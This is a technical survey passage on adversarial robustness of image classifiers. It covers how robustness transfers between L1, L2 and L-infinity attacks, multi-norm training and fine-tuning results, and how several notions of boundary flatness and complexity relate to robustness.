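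Lunk and colleagues also proved a version of the theory for two-layer ReLU networks trained on finite data. The penalty in this version is the average dual norm of the network's input gradient, rather than the area of one boundary. The two are closely related, because integrating the gradient's dual norm over the inputs gives the total weighted area of all the network's level sets, the surfaces where its output is constant. As the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks, the trained networks approach a Bayes classifier that minimises this penalty plus a measure of the network's complexity.

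The theorem requires weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to shrink at the same rate as the budget. Its training objective matches that of Mądry and colleagues for certain losses, such as the error rate, but not for the cross-entropy loss that networks normally use. However, the two objectives gave very similar results in experiments with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. There is no corresponding theorem for deep networks, although Lunk and colleagues expect the result to extend to residual networks.

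Most of the other theorems let the classifier be any set, but a deep network can represent only some sets, and gradient descent may not find the best of them. These theorems also assume that the densities are known. Morris and colleagues have a version for finite data, but it needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples. For CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, that is more than $10^{6900}$ images, ignoring constants.

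The usual budgets may also be too large for the first-order formula. The surface at distance ε outside a boundary has $\prod_i(1+\varepsilon\kappa_i)$ times the boundary's area, and the formula assumes that this factor is close to 1. If all 3,071 principal curvatures were only 0.01, the factor at an L2 budget of 0.5 would be about 4.5 million. Curvatures of opposite sign partly cancel, so the factor for a real boundary may be much closer to 1, but low curvature in each direction doesn't by itself justify the approximation.

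Finally, the penalty applies only to boundary that passes through data. There are no inputs between the concentric spheres of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, so any boundary in that gap has a weighted area of zero. Its robust error is also zero if it stays more than ε from both spheres, whether it is smooth or jagged. If classes of natural images are separated in the same way, the area penalty does not push training toward a flat boundary in the gap between them.

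## Models attacked in a norm they were not trained on

A network trained against L-infinity attacks generally resists L2 attacks less well than one trained against L2 attacks, and vice versa, so robustness is not a single property. Tests of this usually add L1 attacks, typically with a budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, which is enough to change twelve pixel values from 0 to 1. A network's union accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under all three kinds of attack.

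### Robust accuracy across norms

In 2022, Croce and Hein trained one architecture, WideResNet-28-10, against each norm separately. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, ran the same comparison on WideResNet-34-10 and on ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. They compared several methods of updating a network's weights. The figures below are for sharpness-aware minimisation, whose results were the most stable across both architectures. All are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

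| Network | Training norm | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 (2022) | L-infinity | 52.0 | 59.7 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| | L2 | 35.9 | 70.9 | 36.1 | 31.3 |
| | L1 | 30.7 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 30.7 |
| WideResNet-34-10 (2026) | L-infinity | 46.1 | 60.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| | L2 | 29.3 | 67.5 | 29.3 | 24.2 |
| | L1 | 24.9 | 63.8 | 57.6 | 24.9 |
| ViT-B (2026) | L-infinity | 28.1 | 40.8 | 24.8 | 23.4 |
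| | L2 | 25.0 | 56.0 | 37.3 | 24.6 |
| | L1 | 24.7 | 50.6 | 46.2 | 24.7 |

An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 0% in all three norms in Croce and Hein's tests, so training in any norm helps in the others. But against each type of attack, the network trained in that norm did best. In the 2022 results, L-infinity training gave 59.7% against L2 attacks, 11 points less than L2 training. L2 training gave 35.9% against L-infinity attacks, 16 points less than L-infinity training. Transfer is weakest from L-infinity to L1, and for convolutional networks it has hardly changed in four years of work on training methods.

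The transformer is a partial exception. After L-infinity training, it resisted more than twice as many L1 attacks as WideResNet-34-10, even though it classified only 51.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 80.5% for WideResNet-34-10.

*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models and also found that L-infinity-trained networks were least robust to L1 attacks. On average, a model's accuracy in its worst norm was 23.5 points below its L-infinity accuracy. Croce and Hein found drops of 46 to 57 points for five L-infinity models from the same leaderboard, so *Auto-ART*'s smaller drop may reflect a smaller L1 budget or a weaker attack.

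On ImageNet, Croce and Hein used networks that other researchers had trained. None had been trained against L1 from the start, so the L1 row is for an L-infinity network that they retrained against L1 for one pass through the data:

| Network | Training norm | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity | 29.8 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | L2 | 25.0 | 40.5 | 14.0 |
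| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, then L1 | 18.0 | 37.6 | 27.4 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | L-infinity | 35.6 | 40.1 | 3.1 |
| XCiT-S (transformer) | L-infinity | 41.7 | 45.3 | 2.7 |

The L2-trained ResNet-50 came within 5 points of the L-infinity-trained one on L-infinity attacks, while the L-infinity-trained one was 23 points behind on L2 attacks. The transformers kept much more of their robustness against L2 attacks, but almost none against L1 attacks, unlike ViT-B on CIFAR-10.

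### How much of the transfer is overlap

Some transfer is automatic, because the ball for each norm contains smaller balls for the other two. A CIFAR-10 network that resisted every perturbation within its training budget would also resist every perturbation up to these sizes:

| Training budget | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
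| L1, 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

L1 training covers 43% of the L2 budget by overlap alone, which helps explain why L1-trained networks do so well against L2 attacks. L2 training covers 29% of the L-infinity budget. On ImageNet it covers about half, because the L2-trained ResNet-50 had a training budget of 3, and this explains some of the lopsided transfer on that dataset.

Overlap explains much less of the transfer from L-infinity to L2. L-infinity training covers all L2 perturbations only up to a sixteenth of the L2 budget, and many pictures are safe from perturbations that small even without adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified 51.4% of pictures correctly under perturbations three times as large.

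The guarantee is for the worst case, but the overlap is larger for typical perturbations. An L2 perturbation of length 0.5 in a random direction has, on average, only one or two entries above 8/255, so it almost fits inside the L-infinity cube. The perturbations that L-infinity training misses are those concentrated on a few pixel values.

Even an L1 attack hardly needs concentrated perturbations, which change a few values by a large amount, when the network is an ordinary one. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran L1 attacks with an added limit on the change to any single value. Against an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with an L1 budget of 4, one attack succeeded on 96.9% of images without the limit and 93.0% with a limit of 8/255. The limited perturbations all lie inside the usual L-infinity ball, so L-infinity training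 can defend against them, but an attacker can still use concentrated perturbations outside that ball. In their tests, the effect of the limit varied more among adversarially trained networks.

The distance formula for a flat boundary gives a rough estimate of how attack sizes in the two norms compare. Croce and Hein tested MadryLab's L2-trained ResNet-50, the network whose boundary distances Paiton and colleagues measured, and found 29.7% accuracy under L-infinity attacks of size 8/255. Interpolation between Paiton and colleagues' figures gives about the same share of pictures surviving L2 attacks of size 1.2. That L2 size is about 38 times the L-infinity size, a little below the ratio of 44 that the formula predicts for a boundary with a randomly chosen normal.

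MadryLab's L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 scored 88.7% on unaltered images, 50.9% under L-infinity attacks of 8/255 and 59.4% under L2 attacks of 0.5. If accuracy falls linearly with the L-infinity budget, it reaches 59.4% at about 6.2/255, so the ratio of the L2 budget to the L-infinity budget is only about 21. A lower ratio means the boundary's normal is concentrated on fewer pixel values, which is consistent with the sparser gradients that Lunk and colleagues found after L-infinity training. These estimates assume that boundaries are flat and that their normals are similar for all images, and a curved boundary could also lower this network's ratio. But if the estimates are roughly right, the distance and direction of the boundaries are enough to explain how these two networks perform in each other's norm.

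### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can resist both L1 and L-infinity attacks. In their data distribution, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. An input has one strong feature $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1. Because $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ is small, where $\alpha$ is a constant, a single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but a classifier can predict the label well from all the weak features together.

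An L-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can move every weak feature by $-2y\eta$. This gives the weak features exactly the distribution of the other class, while the strong feature stays the same. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature and leave the weak ones alone.

Both attacks produce inputs whose two kinds of feature disagree. Let $p$ be the probability that a classifier answers $+1$ when the strong feature comes from class $+1$ and the weak ones from class $-1$, and let $q$ be that probability when the classes are the other way round. After the L-infinity attack, the first mixture has the true label $+1$ and the second has $-1$. After the L1 attack, the labels are exchanged. The classifier's accuracies are therefore

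$$A_\infty=\tfrac12(1+p-q),\qquad A_1=\tfrac12(1+q-p),$$

and they always add up to 1. Stronger attacks of the same size can only lower them. The average of the two robust accuracies is thus at most 50%, which a classifier can reach by giving every input the same label.

Take 3,072 weak features, a strong feature that is right 90% of the time, and $2\eta=8/255$, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.87. Two simple classifiers then have these accuracies:

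| Features used | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L1, 2 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 90% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| All weak features equally | 81% | 19% | 80% | 64% |

Both classifiers have flat boundaries, with the same kinds of normal vector as the two hyperplanes compared earlier. Curving the boundary would not help, because the proof covers classifiers with boundaries of any shape.

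Tramèr and Boneh extend the theorem to other pairs of dual norms, but the extension leaves out L2, which is its own dual. In L1, overriding the weak features takes a perturbation of size $2\alpha\sqrt d$, or 96 in this example, compared with 2 for the strong feature. In L2 the sizes are $2\alpha$, or 1.74, and 2. The gap between the two kinds of feature therefore doesn't grow with dimension in L2. As the table shows, the strong feature alone gives 90% accuracy against both L2 attacks of 0.5 and L-infinity attacks of 8/255. (The features are not pixel values between 0 and 1, so the budgets are only illustrative.)

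The same proof rules out joint robustness to L-infinity attacks of size $2\eta$ and L2 attacks of length 2, since reversing the strong feature takes a perturbation of size 2 in every norm. When $\alpha$ is 0.87, this is little evidence of a conflict between norms, because an L2 attacker with that budget can override either kind of feature and hold any classifier to at most 50% accuracy without the L-infinity attack. With $\alpha=3$, the weak features together would withstand the L2 attack 84% of the time and the strong feature would withstand the L-infinity attack 90% of the time, but no single classifier could achieve both rates. The model therefore allows a conflict between L2 and L-infinity only at large budgets.

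### Training against several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh tested how far real networks show the same conflict by training wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. Their budgets were smaller than the usual ones, at 4/255 in L-infinity and 7.84 in L1. They trained one network on the stronger of the two attacks for each picture and another on both attacks every time:

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L1 | Both |
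|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both attacks every time | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Stronger attack each time | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If robustness to the two attacks did not conflict, one network could match both specialists and reach up to 66.2% accuracy against both attacks. The best network fell 5.1 points short. The conflict is therefore real, but far from the mutual exclusion in the theorem, which would limit the average of the L-infinity and L1 accuracies to 50%. The networks trained on both attacks also reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, so they evidently had enough capacity to fit both kinds of perturbation, but they generalised less well to new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they could not find features that withstand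 both attacks.

They also tried attacks that mix the two norms, using part of each budget. These mixtures fill the convex hull of the two balls, so against a flat boundary they succeed only where a single-norm attack would too. Mixing lowered the best network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, which suggests that its boundary is close to flat at this scale around most of the images it classifies correctly. A network can therefore have a nearly flat boundary and still perform worse because it has to resist both norms.

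In later work, Croce and Hein found that when a model is trained on the strongest of L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, the L2 attack almost never has the highest loss, as one would expect if the boundary were nearly flat. They therefore trained only on L1 and L-infinity attacks, a method they call E-AT. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 66.4% accuracy against L2 attacks, compared with 68.7% for one trained on L2 attacks alone.

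The cost of covering several norms has stayed much the same for convolutional networks. The next table compares the best union accuracy for each architecture with the robust accuracy of a specialist in the hardest norm, which is L1 in the 2019 row and L-infinity in the others. The 2019 row covers only L1 and L-infinity:

| Network | Year | Specialist | Union | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
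| Wide residual network | 2019 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 5.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 2022 | 48.1% | 44.0% | 4.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2022 | 52.0% | 47.4% | 4.6 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 2026 | 46.1% | 40.6% | 5.4 |
| ViT-B | 2026 | 28.1% | 28.0% | 0.0 |

Yan and colleagues found that joint training made the transformer less robust than the specialists in the other two norms. Its accuracy was 45.2% against L2 attacks and 40.0% against L1 attacks, compared with 56.0% and 46.2% for the specialists. The transformer's L-infinity specialist was also much weaker than the convolutional ones, so it had less L-infinity robustness to lose.

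### Converting a network from one norm to another

Although a network trained in one norm does poorly in another, a little more training can change its specialty. Croce and Hein took two WideResNet-70-16 networks, one trained against L-infinity and one against L2, and fine-tuned each for three passes through CIFAR-10. Their robust accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Original norm | Fine-tuning | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
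|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | None | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| | L2 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
| | L1 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
| | L1 and L-infinity | 54.3 | 78.2 | 58.3 |
| L2 | None | 43.1 | 81.7 | 34.6 |
| | L-infinity | 58.5 | 73.5 | 11.4 |
| | L1 | 29.2 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
| | L1 and L-infinity | 51.9 | 79.2 | 58.8 |

After three passes of fine-tuning, the L-infinity network's L2 accuracy was within two points of the L2 specialist's. Its L1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2% when the fine-tuning used L1 attacks, which was then the best L1 result on CIFAR-10. With both L1 and L-infinity attacks, its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%. A single pass could achieve most of the gain. One pass raised the union accuracy of MadryLab's L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 from 5.0% to 42.8%, and two more added 0.6 points.

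On ImageNet, one pass of L1 and L-infinity training raised the union accuracy of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 from 0% to 21.7% and that of XCiT-S from 2.7% to 26.7%.

To find out how much the original adversarial training contributed, Croce and Hein applied the same fine-tuning to an ordinary ResNet-18. After three passes, its union accuracy was 29.8% and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 66.6%, compared with 41.2% and 82.3% for a ResNet-18 that started with L-infinity training. The ordinary network needed 15 passes to reach a union accuracy of 40.0%. Starting with robustness in one norm thus considerably reduces the fine-tuning needed for robustness in the others, by about a dozen passes here, but an ordinary network can make up most of the difference with more passes.

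Fine-tuning the L-infinity network against L1 also roughly halved its L-infinity accuracy, and fine-tuning the L2 network against L-infinity cut its L1 accuracy by two thirds. These losses would be expected if fine-tuning rotated a boundary that was already some distance from the images, but Croce and Hein did not measure the boundary's normals or curvature before and after fine-tuning. Features useful in every norm could give fine-tuning the same head start.

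*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) identifies L1 and L-infinity as the pair of norms with the main trade-off in robustness, and tries to reduce the loss of robustness. During fine-tuning, it takes the images that the network still classifies correctly under attack in its original norm, and penalises differences between the network's outputs for the L1-attacked and L-infinity-attacked versions of each. It also trains on whichever version has the higher loss. After one epoch, the network had 14% more union robustness on the training set than one fine-tuned with E-AT, and 28% more than one fine-tuned on L1 alone.

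### Do attacks in different norms point the same way?

Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) connect transfer between norms with curvature in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*. They propose that perturbations found under different norms point in very different directions where the decision boundary is strongly curved, and in similar directions where it is nearly flat.

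One study compared two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one trained against L-infinity attacks. For each network, it computed L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations for every image. It then used the L2 perturbations to find a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of them each direction accounts for. Finally, it measured how strongly all three kinds projected onto each direction.

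In the ordinary network, the L1 and L-infinity perturbations spread over almost all of the roughly 3,000 directions. In the L-infinity-trained network, all three kinds of perturbation were concentrated in the first 250 directions, and beyond those the average squared projection was below a tenth of its maximum. Patil and colleagues attribute the change to lower boundary curvature, which they took from earlier studies and did not measure in these networks.

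Low curvature at each image cannot be the whole explanation, because the best L2 and L1 perturbations differ even at a perfectly flat boundary. The L2 perturbation follows the whole normal, while the L1 perturbation follows only its largest entries. For a random normal in 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between the normal and a perturbation along its largest entry is about 0.07. Because pixel values are bounded, an L1 attack with a budget of 12 must change at least a dozen of them, but this raises the cosine only to about 0.2.

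The 250 directions also describe the whole set of pictures. Boundaries that are flat near every picture could still have a different normal at each one, and their perturbations would then span the whole space. The concentration of perturbations in a few hundred directions suggests that the normals at different pictures have more in common after L-infinity training. Local curvature does not measure this similarity, which is a kind of flatness over long distances or a shared reliance on certain image patterns. The comparison included no L2-trained network, so it is unclear whether L2 training has the same effect.

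The closer alignment also did not make the network robust in every norm. It classified 50.2% of pictures correctly under L-infinity attacks and 59.6% under L2 attacks, but only 19.8% under L1 attacks. Patil and colleagues then added random noise to each picture and adjusted how much noise each pixel value received. Accuracy fell to 45.2% under L-infinity attacks but rose to 66.9% under L2 attacks and 46.6% under L1 attacks, and union accuracy doubled from 19.7% to 41.2%. The perturbations also narrowed to about 130 directions. But the type of noise mattered most for L1. On another L-infinity-trained network, accuracy under L1 attacks was 40.1% with noise that occasionally took very large values and 34.6% with Gaussian noise of the same average strength. This fits a simpler explanation, that a network learns to tolerate large changes to single pixel values by seeing them in training.

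### The best results so far

The highest robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 still come from models specialized for a single norm. Bunzel's catalogue of July 2026 lists 75.28% for L-infinity, Sun's strongest L2 network reaches 83.68%, and Croce and Hein reached 70.2% for L1 in 2022. The highest accuracy against all three norms together, at the usual budgets, appears to be the 53.3% that Jiang and Singh reported in 2024. They also reached 29.1% on ImageNet, and 44.6% with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

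The 22-point gap between the best L-infinity and union accuracies on CIFAR-10 overstates how much accuracy is lost by covering all three norms, since the networks differ in size, training data and age. In comparisons on a single architecture, the loss is closer to 5 points for convolutional networks. Older union figures can also be too high. Croce and Hein retested a network with a published union accuracy of 47.0% and found 41.4% with stronger attacks.

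Work in 2026 has mostly moved to other datasets and budgets. *S2O* (2026) extends Jiang and Singh's method with a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights. It reports the best union accuracy for a ResNet-18 at two less common sets of budgets, one with an L-infinity budget of only 2/255 and the other with an L2 budget of 1.5.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. The best earlier methods in its comparison reached 15.9% and 37.5%. Its network contains several expert subnetworks and chooses among them for each input, so it can apply different decision boundaries to different inputs.

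## Other measures of flatness and complexity that do not track robustness in the same way

Sun and Paiton and colleagues measured how flat the decision boundary is near an image. Other researchers use similar words for different properties, such as how little the loss changes when the network's weights change, how many flat pieces make up the whole boundary, or how straight a path a video follows through the network's internal representation. Adversarial training does not affect all these properties in the same way.

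### Flatness in the last layer's weights

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, studied the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights, whereas CURE penalised its curvature with respect to the input. They concentrated on the last layer, which multiplies a list of features $\phi$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to produce the class scores. For one image, their measure, relative sharpness, is

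$$\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$, and each norm is the square root of a sum of squares. A low value means a flat loss. The sum over classes is close to zero whenever the network is confident, whether its answer is right or wrong.

Their argument turns a change in the input into a change in the weights. A small perturbation of the image changes $\phi$ slightly. Since the scores are the product $W\phi$, some small change to $W$ would have changed them in the same way. If the loss is insensitive to small changes in $W$, it should therefore be insensitive to small perturbations of the image too. For a perturbation of L2 length $\delta$, they derive the bound

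$$\text{increase in loss}\;\le\;\frac{L^2\kappa}{2r^2}\,\delta^2+\frac{kmL^6}{24r^3}\,\delta^3 .$$

Here $L$ is an upper limit on how fast the features change with the input, $r$ is a lower limit on the length of $\phi$, $k$ is the number of classes, and $m$ is the number of features. The bound grows quickly with $\delta$, so even a very flat loss guarantees robustness only close to the image.

The proof wrongly omits the gradient of the loss on the grounds that the network is at a minimum. Training minimises the average loss, so the gradients of individual images can cancel without being zero. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a counterexample with three identical inputs, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving an input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss for label 1 by 0.0023, more than 210 times what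 the bound allows.

The missing gradient term matters in real networks too. When Opazo changed the features of five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 by 0.1% of their length, the gradient term was typically about ten times the curvature term. Including the gradient term gives a valid local guarantee, which low sharpness alone does not provide. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' bound on the distance to the decision boundary also includes both the gradient and the curvature.

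### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter and colleagues varied sharpness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. If the last layer has no bias terms, this rescales all the scores and changes sharpness a great deal, but does not move the decision boundary. For example, with two classes and a score difference of 5, doubling the weights makes $\kappa$ about 37 times smaller.

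In tests of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with L2 attacks of length 0.025, a twentieth of the usual budget, the loss rose less for most images when the weights were larger. It stayed almost constant along the first part of the attack's path, then climbed steeply. Images with lower sharpness at the start generally had a longer flat stretch, but these stretches were too short to prevent misclassification at ordinary budgets.

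Under an L-infinity attack of 8/255, the original network had 0% accuracy, and multiplying its weights by 100 raised it to 93%. But adversarial images made for the original network still fooled every scaled version, so the scaling had only masked the gradient. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient alone would not stop it, but with weights multiplied by 100, the computer probably rounds many gradients to exactly zero.

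Walter and colleagues also measured sharpness along the path of an L-infinity attack. It rose to a peak at the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss remained high. The final adversarial images lay in wide, flat regions where the network misclassified them with high confidence. They call these regions the "Uncanny Valley". They found the same pattern in several architectures and on CIFAR-100. In a preliminary test on a WideResNet, a simple threshold on sharpness distinguished adversarial images from unaltered ones with 92% accuracy.

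The formula for $\kappa$ explains this pattern without reference to the boundary's shape. With two classes, $p(1-p)$ is largest at a probability of one half and falls towards zero on either side. An attack on a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, would therefore cross a similar peak and end in a similar valley.

Adversarial training did not lower the trace of the loss Hessian, the part of $\kappa$ that measures curvature. The trace was 1.0 for a ResNet trained against L-infinity attacks of 8/255 and 0.6 for the ordinary network, even though the robust network's flat stretches, measured with L2 attacks, were about 20 times as long. Walter and colleagues attribute the higher trace to the robust network's lower confidence. They did not test a network trained against L2 attacks.

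Flatness in the weights may still be useful for comparing networks. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2026) derived a flat-minima condition for data augmentation to improve robustness, and found that the condition correlates strongly with robustness to several kinds of data shift. This is compatible with the scaling experiment, which shows only that a given network's sharpness can change without the network becoming more robust.

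### How many flat pieces a boundary needs

In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) defined the complexity of a whole decision boundary as the number of flat pieces in it. Nobody knows the simplest accurate boundary for a set of photographs, so they asked when robustness would require more pieces than accuracy alone.

A single flat boundary can generally separate an image with $d$ pixel values from its $d$ nearest training images from another class. Let $r'$ be the L2 distance from the image to the closest point in these neighbours' convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. A flat boundary with all the neighbours on one side has the whole hull on that side too. The boundary therefore has to bend if a robust classifier must give the closest hull point the same label as the image.

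Kienitz and colleagues say that robust training provably needs a more complex boundary once the perturbation size reaches $R^*$, the smallest $r'$ in a dataset. On CIFAR-10, $R^*$ is 0.578. The closest two training images from different classes are 2.751 apart, so a sufficiently complex boundary could stay 1.375 away from every image. On MNIST, $R^*$ is 1.654, but no boundary can stay more than 1.199 from every digit, so their argument does not show that a more complex boundary is needed.

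The CIFAR-10 threshold is slightly above the usual L2 budget of 0.5, but it assumes that only one image moves, whereas adversarial training also perturbs the neighbours. A flat boundary between an image and a hull at distance $r'$ can stay at most $r'/2$ from both, which lowers the threshold to 0.289. Robustness at the usual budget therefore requires some bending that accuracy alone does not. The amount may be small, because only 132 of the 450,000 pairs of an image and another class have an $r'$ below 1.375.

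These thresholds do not convert directly to L-infinity. Kienitz and colleagues calculate that changing 340 entries by 8/255 gives a perturbation as long as $R^*$. They also conclude that a budget of 4/255 is too small, but they count only the 1,024 pixels and ignore that each has three colour values. Changing all 3,072 values by 4/255 gives an L2 length of 0.87, well above $R^*$. Sufficient length is still not enough, because the hull point must lie inside the L-infinity cube, and a large change to one pixel value could put it outside.

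### Flat beside every image, but with more pieces

Four points in a plane show how a boundary can become flatter near the images and more complex overall. One image of class 1 is at (0, 2.2), and three images of class 2 are at (0, −0.2), (−4, 2.3) and (4, 2.3). The class 1 image lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no straight line separates the classes.

The V-shaped boundary $y=|x|$ classifies all four correctly with two straight pieces. Its tip is only 0.2 from the image at (0, −0.2), and there the boundary turns by 90 degrees. Now cut off the tip with a horizontal piece at height 1, which gives the boundary $y=\max(|x|,1)$:

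| Boundary | Straight pieces | Distance to the nearest image | Sharpest corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2 | 0.2 | 90 degrees |
| V with its tip cut off | 3 | 1.2 | 45 degrees |

The point on the new boundary closest to each image lies in the middle of a straight stretch, so the boundary is flat where its curvature would be measured. The new boundary is also six times as far from the nearest image as the V is, yet it has one more straight piece.

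A boundary at this distance must include the third piece. The images at (0, 2.2) and (0, −0.2) are 2.4 apart, so a boundary that stays 1.2 from both must pass horizontally through the point halfway between them, then turn upwards on both sides to pass above the other two images. The measure of Kienitz and colleagues detects part of this. The image at (0, 2.2) is 2.04 from the hull of its two nearest neighbours, so a single straight line can stay at most 1.02 from all three.

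For the concentric spheres, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved a much larger version of the same effect, in which the number of linear regions grows exponentially with dimension. Local measurements such as Sun's would not reveal it, because adjacent pieces can meet at a slight angle.

### Do robust networks learn more pieces?

To test their theory, Kienitz and colleagues took thirteen robust CIFAR-10 networks from the model collection behind RobustBench, retrained the same architectures in the ordinary way, and tested every network on the 132 hull points. In their appendix, they report that the robust networks gave between 61% and 95% of these points the same label as the original image, compared with 43% to 64% for the ordinary networks. Every robust network kept the label more often than its ordinary counterpart. They conclude that robust networks learn more complex boundaries.

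This evidence is indirect, because nobody counted the pieces. All the hull points are within 1.375 of their images, so a boundary that simply lies farther away would leave more of them with the original label. The boundary has to bend only if the network classifies all the neighbours correctly. Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images, so some may have misclassified a few neighbours instead. The comparison also does not separate L2 from L-infinity training. At least one of the thirteen networks was trained with the augmentation method AugMix and designed to handle corruptions rather than adversarial attacks.

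The required labels are also questionable. Most of the hull points look like heavily blurred versions of the original image, with no recognisable object, so there is little reason for a network to give them the original label. In a further experiment, Kienitz and colleagues added a larger set of such points to the training data with the original images' labels. Accuracy on unaltered test images fell, while accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 52.1% to 60.0%.

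Exact counts are possible for small networks, and they show the opposite trend. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, trained networks with two inputs and two hidden layers, and averaged the number of straight boundary pieces over ten runs:

| Training | Spiral-shaped data | Nine Gaussian clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 377 | 43 |
| With Gaussian noise | 272 | 41 |
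| Against L-infinity attacks | 259 | 36 |

On the spirals, L-infinity training removed almost a third of the pieces and raised accuracy on unaltered data from 93.6% to 99.4%. Noise removed nearly as many pieces, so most of the reduction does not depend on adversarial examples.

The two results are compatible, since Kienitz and colleagues compare a robust boundary with the simplest accurate one, whereas Piwek and colleagues compare it with the one that ordinary training produces. Ordinary training can leave many bends that are unnecessary for accuracy, and robust training can remove those while adding a few that are necessary for robustness. Whether the total number of bends rises or falls depends on the problem. In an experiment with three ordinarily trained ReLU networks, *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that the networks' boundaries were far simpler than that of a nearest-neighbour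 classifier, which was much more robust. For photographs, where counting bends is impractical, it remains unknown whether adversarial training raises or lowers the total.

### How sharply a video turns inside a network

Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measured another kind of curvature in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*. Earlier experiments had suggested that human vision represents natural videos along straighter paths than the raw pixels follow, and the team tested whether networks do the same.

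Let $x_t$ be a layer's output for frame $t$ of a video. The step from the previous frame is $v_t=x_t-x_{t-1}$, and the curvature at that frame is the angle between successive steps,

$$c_t=\arccos\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|_2\,\|v_{t+1}\|_2}.$$

The curvature of a video is the average of these angles. It is zero if the representation moves in a straight line and 90 degrees if it makes a right-angled turn at every frame. Harrington and colleagues used twelve greyscale videos of eleven frames each, with subjects such as rippling water and a person walking. They subtracted the curvature of the pixels from that of the layer just before classification, so a negative result means the network straightened the video.

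The main comparison used ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a restricted version of ImageNet. Ordinary networks had the most curved representations. Adversarial training under either norm lowered the curvature, in most cases to below that of the pixels. Larger L-infinity perturbation budgets lowered it further. The L2-trained networks had the straightest representations, but the size of their budget made little difference.

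Harrington and colleagues suggest that L2 training straightens more because it allows a larger ε, but the two values of ε are measured in different norms. An L-infinity ε of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations of L2 length up to 1.74, longer than any allowed by an L2 ε of 0.5 or 1. The difference may instead come from the shape of the perturbations, or from something else in training.

### Straightness as a predictor of robust accuracy

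Straightness predicts robust accuracy only loosely. Harrington and colleagues ran one of AutoAttack's four attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks and report that those that straightened videos more were also more accurate under attack. They say this holds for both L2 and L-infinity but give no correlation coefficient, and the caption of their plot lists only L2 training, with budgets of 0 (ordinary training), 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Since the L2 budget hardly affected curvature, the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, which makes it weak evidence that straightness can rank robust networks.

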